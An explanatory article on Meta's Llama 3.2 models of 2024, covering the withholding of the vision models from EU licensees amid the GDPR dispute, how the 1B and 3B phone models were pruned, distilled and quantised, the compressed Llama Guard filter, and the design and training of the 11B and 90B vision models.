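# Llama 3.2: Meta's small on-device and vision models of 2024, and their exclusion of EU licensees

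## Llama in mid-2024 and Meta's dispute with EU regulators

Llama 3.2 is a set of four AI language models that Meta released on 25 September 2024. Two are small text models for phones. The other two accept images as well as text, and Meta presented them in its release post, *Llama 3.2* (2024), as the first Llama models to do so. Anyone who accepted the licence could download and use the models, except that Meta withheld the rights to the image models from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. People remember the release largely for this restriction, which Meta had announced two months earlier and blamed on the unpredictability of European regulation.

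### The Llama models up to July 2024

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), the numbers it learns in training. The "8B" in a model's name means it has about eight billion of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical paper by Meta's Llama team, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers use example answers and human feedback to tune it to follow instructions.

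Llama models are open-weight, meaning that anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI's GPT-4 and most other leading models of the time ran only on servers that their owners controlled. Meta calls Llama open source, though its terms are more restrictive than that phrase usually implies. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and every licensee had to follow an Acceptable Use Policy, which contained the EU exclusion. Open weights also limit what a regulator can achieve after a release, because a company can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, as it could switch off a chatbot in one country.

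The first Llama appeared in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 in 8B and 70B sizes. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which updated both and added a 405B model. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described the new model as the first openly available one to rival the best closed models. Meta pre-trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Its context window, the most tokens it could process at once, was 128,000.

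Two facts about the training data are relevant to the dispute. About 8 per cent of the tokens were multilingual text, so European languages other than English had a small share. The team also filtered out websites likely to hold large amounts of personally identifiable information, which reduces the personal data in a web-sized collection but is unlikely to remove all of it.

Llama 3.1 handled text only. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports experiments with multimodal versions that could take in images, video and speech, but the team considered these "not yet ready for release".

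### What the two EU laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. A company that trains a model on such data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's interests do not override. It also can't collect data for one purpose and then reuse it for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation. National data protection authorities enforce the law. Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead on its cases, but the authorities of other member states can object to what the DPC proposes.

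The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems and models as products. A company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, almost a year after Llama 3.2 came out.

### The dispute, March to September 2024

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had posted on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May, it sent users more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form. On 10 June, Fratta (2024), who worked on privacy policy at Meta, set out the company's case in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. The material would include posts, comments, and photos with their captions,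 but no private messages between friends and family. Meta would rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so it would not ask for consent. Fratta argued that models trained without this material would misunderstand Europe's languages and culture, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to the authorities of eleven member states and asked them to act urgently, because Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June, as Kroet (2024) reported in *Meta stops EU roll-out of AI model due to regulatory concerns*. According to Meyer (2024) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, the activists argued that Meta had no secure legal basis and that people who joined Facebook years ago had not signed up to supply training data.

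Meta paused the plan on 14 June. Accounts differ on whose decision this was. The DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", after what it called intensive engagement. In an update to Fratta's post, Meta said the DPC had made a request on behalf of the other European authorities, and called it a step backwards for European innovation. Some later press reports, including Axios' *Scoop* (2024), said Meta had received an order. In its fullest account, the DPC (2025) said it found "a number of issues" with the plan and passed on its concerns, after which Meta told it of the pause. Neither DPC statement mentions a formal order, so "request" is probably the better word.

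The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also made a "request to pause and review" the plans, and in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) an official thanked Meta for responding. Meta also held back its chatbot assistant, Meta AI, from Europe, saying that without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

A month later, on 17 July, Axios published a statement in which Meta promised to release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, "but not in the EU", citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta would also withhold later multimodal models from the EU. European companies would be unable to use them, and companies elsewhere might be unable to sell products built on them in Europe. Llama 3.1, the text-only model that Meta was about to release, would still be available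 in the EU. According to BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns*, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not comment on one company's decision, but said that all companies were welcome to offer services if they complied with EU law.

In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion on AI training under the GDPR. (The board gave it in December, and Meta revived its training plan in 2025.) On 19 September a group of executives and researchers published an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed it alongside the heads of Spotify, SAP, Klarna and Ericsson. Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024) discloses in its introduction that Meta coordinated the effort. The signatories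 complained that regulatory decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable" and asked for quick, consistent ones that would let companies train on European data.

Llama 3.2 came out six days later. Meta's long release post mentions Europe only in half a sentence, which refers readers to the Acceptable Use Policy for details of "the multimodal availability in Europe".

### GDPR or the AI Act?

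Journalists gave two explanations for the July decision. Axios and a Guardian report, published in the Irish Examiner as *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans*, attributed it to the GDPR and the question of how Meta could lawfully train on European data, and ruled out the AI Act. Others pointed to the AI Act. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*, drawing on coverage in The Verge, discussed the decision alongside the Act's recently finalized deadlines and described duties on copyright, transparency and uses such as predictive policing that companies had to meet by August 2026. Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* blamed the Act outright.

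The timing suggested that Meta was concerned about the AI Act, since the EU had settled those deadlines only the week before. But the Meta statement that Silicon UK quotes mentions only the "regulatory environment", not the Act. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted at the time that the company had not said exactly what concerned it.

Meta's other statements point to the GDPR. A representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law, and that training on European data was key to making products that reflect the region. In July 2024 the existing law on that subject was the GDPR; the AI Act was not yet in force. The September letter mentions the GDPR and the data protection authorities but not the AI Act. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons read it the same way: "The focus of concern lies on the data." Meta may also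 have worried about the AI Act, but its public statements give little evidence of that.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The GDPR explanation is incomplete, because the law covers personal data in both text and images, yet Meta kept offering text-only Llama models in the EU. The closest explanation for the difference is a line in the Irish Examiner, in the reporter's words rather than Meta's, that the text models "were not trained on EU Meta user data". This would explain it if Meta had trained the image models on such data or planned to. But Meta had paused that training in June, a month before it announced the exclusion. If the pause also covered the image models, they were in the same position as the text models.

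Meta may have had later models in mind. The plan that Fratta described included public photos and their captions, the kind of material that teaches a model to connect pictures with words, and the July announcement covered future multimodal models as well as the next one. Even if this guess is right, keeping the finished model out of the EU would not have made the training lawful, because the GDPR protects European Instagram users whose data Meta uses, wherever it later releases the model. Withholding the model does lower the risk that a regulator orders Meta to withdraw weights it can no longer recall, but Meta accepted that risk with Llama 3.1.

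Meta's argument that its products would be second-rate without Europeans' data doesn't fully explain the exclusion either. Meyer points out that X and LinkedIn also refrained from training on that data but kept offering their AI features in Europe, while Meta held that deployment without local knowledge wasn't worth it. Meta's position is coherent for a chatbot assistant but fits downloadable models badly, since developers can train those further on their own data, and Meta was supplying Europeans with text models that lacked the same data.

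Meta's case is stronger on the United Kingdom, which kept a nearly identical copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Meta did not exclude the country, even though the British regulator had also asked for a pause, and told Axios that it did not face the same uncertainty there. Its complaint was therefore about how regulators applied the law, and later events partly support it. In September Meta resumed its British plans after promising to make objecting easier, while the pause in the EU had no end date. Meyer notes, however, that the British regulator had not given full approval and was still watching.

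Meta had one authority to satisfy in Britain. In the EU, according to the Irish Examiner, it feared that another country's authority could halt the process even if the DPC agreed. This unpredictability was at least partly real. According to Meta's opponent noyb (2024), the DPC first approved Meta's plans and then made a "U-turn" when other regulators pushed back. Max Schrems, the lawyer who chairs noyb, told Meyer that Meta's side was "absolutely right that there are conflicting views" among the authorities. In GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, gave the example of collecting data from the open web, on which the GDPR is unclear and the Dutch and French authorities had come to somewhat different conclusions.

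Critics still thought Meta was trying to pressure regulators. When Meta held back its assistant in June, Schrems said the announcement read "a bit like 'collective punishment'", where the whole continent loses a product because one European insists on their rights. noyb added that Meta could launch any product if it asked users for consent, which the GDPR clearly allows. Meta preferred to rely on legitimate interests, which Fratta called the most appropriate basis for processing public data at the scale training needs. Far fewer people would presumably have opted in than failed to opt out. GZERO Media called the September letter "a pressure campaign with few specifics" and quoted Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, who noted that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign and that the signatories never explained the inconsistency they complained of. By contrast, *Meta Withholds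 Models From Europe*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that EU regulation had prompted a decision that probably set back European AI and did little for citizens.

Schrems was talking about the assistant and GZERO Media about the letter, so neither charge was aimed at the exclusion itself. The letter does connect the charges to the exclusion, however. Its signatories warned that the EU would miss out on open models and multimodal models, and that Europeans would watch others build on technologies they could not have. They did not mention that Meta, which had organised the letter, had already decided to withhold an open multimodal model from the EU. Part of the loss they described was therefore Meta's own choice. Meta could have been unsure of the law and still seen an advantage in withholding a product from its regulators' voters. It therefore had a reason to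 announce the exclusion prominently in July, whatever its lawyers thought of the risk.

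## The 1B and 3B text models for phones

Meta built Llama 3.2 1B and 3B because earlier Llama models were too large to be practical on a phone. The EU exclusion did not cover these two models.

### What a phone can hold

A chatbot app normally sends each prompt to a data centre, where a large model writes the reply. Meta said that running the model on the phone instead lets replies start sooner, because nothing has to travel over a network, and keeps private data on the device. Its example was an app that summarises someone's last ten messages, picks out the tasks in them and sends calendar invitations for follow-up meetings. The developer also doesn't pay for server time, and the app can still send harder requests to a larger model in the cloud.

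Memory is the main limit on running a language model on a phone. The phone has to read nearly all of the model's parameters for every token it produces, so the whole model needs to fit in working memory. Meta released the parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so the 1B model (1.23 billion parameters) needs about 2.5 GB and the 3B model (3.21 billion) about 6.4 GB. At four bits per parameter, they would need about 0.6 GB and 1.6 GB. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and many phones in 2024 had 8 GB or less for the operating system and all open apps. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper on a safety filter built from the 1B model, adds that the operating system can throttle apps that claim large blocks of memory.

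Long prompts also need memory, because the model stores vectors for each token in its context and uses them to process later tokens. In the 3B model these vectors take about 115 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so filling the advertised context window of 128,000 tokens would take about 15 GB, more than twice as much as the weights. The 1B model would need a little over 4 GB. Most phones therefore don't have enough memory to use the full window.

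### Pruning Llama 3.1 8B

Meta made the small models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B with structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, such as layers or rows of weights. Deleting scattered individual weights would leave the network's matrices the same shape, so ordinary chips would run it little faster. Meta made all the cuts at once, whereas other methods alternate small cuts with retraining.

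*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* lists the dimensions of all three models, which show what Meta removed.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 16 |
| Width (length of each token's vector) | 4,096 | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Inner width of the feed-forward block | 14,336 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Attention heads × size of each | 32 × 128 | 24 × 128 | 32 × 64 |
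| Parameters per layer, calculated from the rows above | 218 million | 101 million | 61 million |

Each layer has an attention block, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each vector separately. Meta kept 28 of the 32 layers for the 3B model but cut each to less than half its former size. For the 1B model, it kept 16 layers and cut each to less than a third of its former size.

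The vocabulary stayed at 128,256 tokens, which is large for a small model. The 1B model's table of token vectors holds 263 million parameters, over a fifth of the total. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate tables to read tokens in and to score the next token, while the small models use one table for both.

Meta has not explained how it chose what to cut, and *Llama Herd Expands*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, calls the method "unspecified". Fedorov and colleagues do describe how they later pruned the 1B model further. They compared the vector entering each layer with the vector leaving it, using cosine similarity:

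similarity = (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ ‖x_out‖)

A layer whose average similarity is close to 1 barely changes its input, so the network can work without it. (The paper says to cut layers with low similarity, but this must be a slip, because the reason it gives is that these layers change their input very little.) The paper's method also removed the units with the weakest average activity from the feed-forward blocks. Meta may have used similar measures to make the 1B and 3B models.

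### Distillation

A network performs poorly right after pruning because its remaining parts were trained to work with the ones removed. Meta restored performance with more pre-training, on up to 9 trillion tokens, and used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as the teachers.

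A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. It turns the logits z into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Ordinary pre-training penalises the model by −ln q(actual next token), so only the token that really came next counts as correct. Distillation replaces this single right answer with the teacher's whole distribution p:

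L = −Σ_v p(v) ln q(v)

This is the standard form, and Fedorov and colleagues used this kind of cross-entropy for their filter. The model card describes the teachers' logits only as "token-level targets" and doesn't give the exact loss or explain how Meta combined two teachers.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has three tokens: "mat", "sofa" and "moon". The teacher's logits are 2.64, 1.61 and 0. Their exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, which add up to 20, so the teacher's probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The student currently gives 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Its distillation loss is

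−(0.70 ln 0.50 + 0.25 ln 0.20 + 0.05 ln 0.30) ≈ 0.95

The lowest possible value is about 0.75, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to p − q, here +0.20 for "mat", +0.05 for "sofa" and −0.25 for "moon". If the text continued with "mat", ordinary training would move these logits in proportion to +0.50, −0.20 and −0.30, lowering "sofa" even though it is a good continuation. The teacher's probabilities include information about such alternatives at every token, so a student can learn more from the same text.

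Running the teachers to produce the logits took 86,000 GPU hours, compared with about 830,000 to train the two students. Nine trillion tokens is more than half of what Meta used for its 405B model, so this stage was closer to a new pre-training run starting from pruned weights than to a brief retraining after pruning. Neither the model card nor the release post compares the results with a 3B model trained from scratch, so it's hard to tell how much the pruning contributed.

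### Post-training and test scores

Meta then turned the pre-trained models into assistants through several rounds of post-training, each with three steps:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on prompts paired with good example answers.
- **Rejection sampling** has the model write several answers to a prompt. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the best for further training.
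- **Direct preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers in which one is better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and a fixed copy of the model serves as a reference to stop it drifting too far.

Meta extended the context window to 128,000 tokens at this stage. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, the synthetic training examples came from Llama 3.1 405B.

The model card gives these 2024 results for the finished assistants, all from Meta's own tests. Higher is better.

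| Test | What it measures | 1B | 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 49.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a length limit | 59.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems in words | 44.4 | 77.7 | 84.5 |
| MGSM | Similar maths problems in several languages | 24.5 | 58.2 | 68.9 |
| BFCL V2 | Calling software functions correctly | 25.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
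| TLDR9+ | Summarising, scored by overlap with a reference summary | 16.8 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Multi-needle | Finding several facts hidden in a long text | 75.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |

Random guessing would score 25 on MMLU. The 3B model has less than half the parameters of the 8B model but kept most of its ability, and did at least as well on function calls and summaries. The 1B model is much weaker. It got only about a quarter of function calls right, and Meta's example of an app that sends calendar invitations depends on them. Both models scored roughly 8 to 10 points lower on MMLU in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese than in English.

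In its release post, Meta compared the models with two small open-weight rivals, Google's Gemma 2 2.6B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Meta said the 3B model beat both at following instructions, summarising, rewriting prompts and using tools, and called the 1B model "competitive with Gemma". Those are sensible tasks for a phone, but the list is selective. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, a page that collects published scores, gives Phi-3.5-mini 69.0 on MMLU and 86.2 on GSM8K, which are 6 and 9 points above the 3B model. Developers' test set-ups differ, so small gaps mean little, but with gaps this large, Phi-3.5-mini was probably better at knowledge and maths.

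### The quantised versions of October 2024

The first release stored each weight in 16 bits, which made the 3B model too large for many phones. A month later, Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) announced versions that store most weights in four bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Quantisation therefore divides the weights into small groups, gives each group a step size, and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps between −8 and 7. Fedorov and colleagues set the step to the group's largest absolute weight divided by 7.5. If that weight is 0.30, the step is 0.04, and a weight of 0.09 becomes two steps, or 0.08. But if the group also contains a weight of 3.0, the step grows to 0.4 and the 0.09 becomes zero. Meta used groups of 32 weights, so one unusually large weight can reduce the precision of only 31 others.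 It also rounded the vectors passing through the network to eight bits.

Simple rounding after training cut the 1B model's GSM8K score from 44.4 to 33.1. Meta offered two better methods.

Quantisation-aware training simulates rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well once rounded. Rounding has no useful slope for training to follow, so it is usually ignored when calculating how to adjust the weights. Meta started from the fine-tuned models and ran another full round of supervised fine-tuning with simulated rounding. It then froze the weights and trained LoRA adapters, small extra matrices that stay at 16 bits and correct the remaining errors. A final round of direct preference optimisation adjusted both the adapters and the previously frozen weights.

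SpinQuant quantises a model after training. It multiplies the weights by a rotation matrix and the vectors they act on by the reverse rotation. The two rotations cancel out, so the network computes the same result, but they spread outliers across many numbers, which reduces rounding error. Meta learned the rotations from 800 samples of Wikipedia text. This took 1.7 GPU hours for the 1B model, compared with 1,300 for quantisation-aware training with LoRA. SpinQuant is a little less accurate, but developers can apply it to their own modified models without access to Meta's training data.

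Meta measured the results on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone:

| Version | File size (MB) | Memory in use (MB) | Tokens written per second | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 16-bit | 2,358 | 3,185 | 19.2 | 49.3 |
| 1B, SpinQuant | 1,083 | 1,921 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 1B, training with LoRA | 1,127 | 2,255 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| 3B, 16-bit | 6,129 | 7,419 | 7.6 | 63.4 |
| 3B, SpinQuant | 2,435 | 3,726 | 19.7 | 62.0 |
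| 3B, training with LoRA | 2,529 | 4,060 | 18.5 | 62.4 |

On average, the files shrank by 56 per cent and memory use by 41 per cent, while the phone generated tokens 2.5 times as fast and processed prompts 4.2 times as fast. File size multiplied by generation speed is between 45 and 54 GB per second for all six versions. That is what one would expect if the phone spent most of its time fetching weights from memory, which would explain why smaller weights give faster replies.

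The 1B files are still well above the 0.6 GB expected at four bits per parameter. Meta kept the table of token vectors at eight bits, and the phone software apparently needs separate copies for input and output, which together take up about half a gigabyte. Meta also limited the quantised models to a context of 8,000 tokens because phones have little memory to spare.

### Llama Guard 3 1B

Developers often pair a chatbot with a second model that checks its conversations for harmful content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's version, a fine-tuned 7B model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. A phone that can barely hold one model has little room for another, so Meta built a filter from Llama 3.2 1B and compressed it from 2,858 MB to 438 MB.

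Fedorov and colleagues first cut the network from 16 layers to 12 and narrowed its feed-forward blocks from 8,192 to 6,400. They then quantised the weights to four bits. Because a filter only has to output "safe", "unsafe" or the number of a harm category, it needs just 20 distinct tokens, so they deleted the output weights for all the others. That reduced the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000. Distillation from the 8B version of Llama Guard recovered some of the lost quality.

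The compressed filter generated at least 30 tokens a second on a Motorola Razr phone. In English it scored slightly higher than the uncompressed one on F1 (0.904 against 0.899), a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching unsafe content without raising false alarms. The paper describes its performance overall as "comparable or superior", which overstates the results for some languages. The compressed filter flagged 13.5 per cent of harmless conversations in German and 7.2 per cent in French, compared with 6 and 1.2 per cent for the uncompressed one.

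### Use in research, and later small models

Researchers adopted the small models because they could retrain them with little compute and change them at will. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, to study why some models improve far more than others under reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

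The task was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and were trained for 250 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. After about 30 steps, Qwen began writing longer answers and improved sharply. It finished at about 60 per cent, and Llama at about 30.

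Gandhi and colleagues suspected that four behaviors explained the difference: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count these in the answers. Even before the training, Qwen's answers showed all four more often than Llama's, which rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

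To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong but still showed the habits. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone did not help.

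Llama might have learned something specific to Countdown from examples of the same puzzle, so the team also trained it on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, selected and rewritten to contain the habits. Llama again caught up with Qwen, whereas similar text without the habits brought little improvement.

These controls are good evidence that the habits caused the improvement on Countdown. They are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the study tested only one puzzle, which particularly rewards trial and error, and the authors expect other tasks to favour other habits. The 3B model may have inherited its lack of backtracking through distillation, since Llama 3.1 70B, one of its teachers, also rarely backtracked.

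Small open models have since moved well past these two. According to *Vision-Language, Compact and Open*, by 2025 Google's Gemma 3 4B roughly matched Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta had pruned to make the 1B and 3B. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta's newest local model scored 83.5 per cent on the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.8. However, the new model has 30 billion parameters, which makes it far too large for most phones.

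## The 11B and 90B vision models

Meta built the 11B and 90B models by adding parts that process images to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, whose parameters it left unchanged. Both models reply only in text. At two bytes per parameter, they need about 21 GB and 178 GB of memory, so they run on workstations and servers, not phones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method most fully, though it covers the experimental versions of July 2024. The released models follow the same design but differ in details such as image resolution.

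### From pixels to vectors

Meta gives the example of someone who shows the model a graph of a small business's sales and asks which month was best. Suppose the graph is 1120 by 1120 pixels, which Ashoori and Bergmann, in *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx*, give as the maximum resolution. The software first cuts the image into square tiles. A copy of the 11B assistant's configuration file on Hugging Face sets the tiles at 560 pixels a side and allows up to four, so the graph fills a two-by-two grid exactly. Each tile then divides into patches of 14 by 14 pixels:

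560 / 14 = 40 patches along each side of a tile

40 × 40 = 1,600 patches per tile

4 × 1,600 = 6,400 patches for the whole image

The model probably also uses one summary vector per tile, which would bring the total to 6,404 image tokens. The July paper gives a figure of 2,308 image tokens for four tiles of 336 pixels, which equals 4 × (24 × 24 + 1).

Meta's code at first listed a different tile size, 448 pixels, for the 11B model. When the developer yaoyu-33 asked about the mismatch in *Image size question*, Meta replied that only the 11B base model, the version before post-training, uses 448. The other three versions use 560.

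A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. Meta trained it on 2.5 billion image-text pairs to give an image and its caption similar vectors. An encoder trained this way learns what a picture shows but loses detail about where things are, which matters for reading a sales graph. Meta therefore kept the output of five intermediate layers as well as the final one, and added eight more layers at the end. For each patch, the encoder joins six vectors of 1,280 numbers into one of 7,680. With the extra layers, the encoder has about 850 million parameters.

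### Cross-attention

Ordinary attention lets each token's vector draw on earlier tokens, while cross-attention lets it draw on the image. The text supplies the queries, and the image supplies the keys and values:

q_i = W_Q t_i,  k_j = W_K p_j,  v_j = W_V p_j

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here t_i is the vector at text position i, and p_j is the vector for patch j, converted to the language model's width. The model learns the three matrices W in training, and d is the length of a query, 128 in both models. *Prompt-Aware Adapter* (2024) notes that the weights a_ij for each word add up to 1, so each word has a fixed amount of attention spread across the patches. If the query for "best month" matches the keys of the patches around the tallest bar, the output consists mostly of those patches' values. The model then adds this output to the text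 vector. In practice each layer runs 32 or 64 such calculations in parallel, and they rarely have roles as clear as the one in this example.

These cross-attention layers make up the adapter that joins the encoder to the language model. The 11B model has eight of them. The first comes after three of the original layers and the rest follow at intervals of four. The 90B model has 20, according to the configuration of a model derived from it on Hugging Face. Each new layer also has its own feed-forward block, which makes it about as large as an ordinary layer, and the model sizes follow from that:

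| Billions of parameters, calculated from the configurations | 11B | 90B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 text model | 8.0 (32 layers) | 70.6 (80 layers) |
| Cross-attention layers | 1.7 (8 layers) | 17.1 (20 layers) |
| Vision encoder | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 10.6 | 88.6 |

Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, lists totals of 10.6 billion and 88.8 billion parameters for the two models. Outside researchers had already added image input to earlier Llama models using far fewer new parameters. LLaMA-Adapter V2 needed only 14 million trainable parameters, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

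### Why Meta froze the language model

Meta trained the encoder and the adapter but kept the language model's parameters fixed. If a prompt contains no image, the software skips the cross-attention layers, leaving only Llama 3.1. A company using the 8B or 70B text model could switch to the vision version without retesting its text features, which is why Meta called the new models "drop-in replacements".

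On four text tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and multilingual problems, the model card gives the 11B and 90B models exactly the same scores as the July paper gives Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Ashoori and Bergmann of IBM wrote that the text scores had improved slightly, but Meta's tables show no change.

The July paper lists other advantages. Separate teams could develop the language and vision parts in parallel, and text and images didn't compete for the same parameters during training. The design also saves computation when the model runs, because the 6,400 patch vectors never pass through the language model's feed-forward blocks, which hold about four-fifths of the parameters in each layer.

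The disadvantage of freezing the language layers is that they learned from text alone and can't adapt to images. The new layers have to convert visual information into a form the frozen ones can use, which may be why the adapter is so large. Meta has not published a comparison with an unfrozen version, so it is hard to measure how much freezing limits the model. In a related experiment, a reward model trained to judge answers about images was generally more accurate with its language part frozen. Meta kept training the vision encoder because this improved results, especially at reading text in images.

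Developers who fine-tune the models can choose whether to train the language model. PyTorch's fine-tuning library freezes it by default but has a setting to train it, according to the documentation page *llama3_2_vision_11b*.

### Training on six billion image-text pairs

The first stage used about 6 billion images paired with text, much of it noisy. Meta removed pairs whose caption matched the image poorly, near-duplicate images and non-English captions. It also thinned out common subjects. If a caption contained any phrase rarer than a threshold T, the pair stayed. Otherwise, each phrase had a √(T/f) chance of keeping the pair, where f is the phrase's frequency. A phrase 100 times as common as the threshold therefore had a one-in-ten chance. Removing non-English captions is probably why the finished models officially support only English for questions about images, though they handle eight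 languages in text.

Meta's handling of training images and user posts bears on its privacy dispute with European regulators. Meta blurred the faces in all its training images, which reduces the personal data but doesn't eliminate it, since captions can still name people. Meta didn't say in the July paper where the images came from. In *Connect 2024* (2024), published on the day of the release, Meta said it used public Facebook and Instagram posts to develop its AI products but had not trained Llama 3.2 on posts with a restricted audience. This leaves open whether public posts by Europeans were in the data.

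The second stage used about 500 million better examples at higher resolution. Some 350 million came from the first set, selected for richer captions. The other 150 million included:

- images with boxes drawn around the objects that the text mentions
- screenshots of web pages with the code that produced them
- questions and answers about images
- captions written by an early version of the model, which were more thorough than the originals
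- computer-generated charts, tables and equations

Meta had trained the adapter on the base version of Llama 3.1. For post-training, it replaced the base model's parameters with those of the finished text assistant, again keeping them frozen. The tuning data included more than 3 million synthetic examples. Because a text model can't process images, it wrote questions and answers from captions or from text found in the pictures, and Meta then paired these with the images. Meta could also have the model write questions about a table of data, then render the table as a chart.

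The team used a similar method to make answer pairs for direct preference optimisation. A text model introduced small errors into correct answers, such as a changed object or a wrong sum. To teach reasoning, the team had the vision model write several explanations for questions with known answers, and kept those that reached the right answer. Some of these explanations were still wrong, mostly on questions the model seldom got right, so the team discarded those questions.

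Training the two models took 2.02 million GPU hours, with post-training making up less than 0.5% of the total. Ashoori and Bergmann compare this total with the 7 million GPU hours Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 70B alone.

### Test scores and open rivals in 2024

The table shows Meta's results for the finished models beside the results the July paper lists for two leading closed models of the time. Higher scores are better.

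| Test | What it measures | 11B | 90B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 50.7 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 83.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 90.8 |
| AI2 Diagram | Questions about science diagrams | 91.1 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| DocVQA | Questions about scanned documents | 88.4 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The Llama models came close to the leaders at reading charts and documents but were well behind on MMMU, which also requires subject knowledge and reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of that test, the 90B model scored 45.2 when the question was given as text and 33.8 when it was part of the image.

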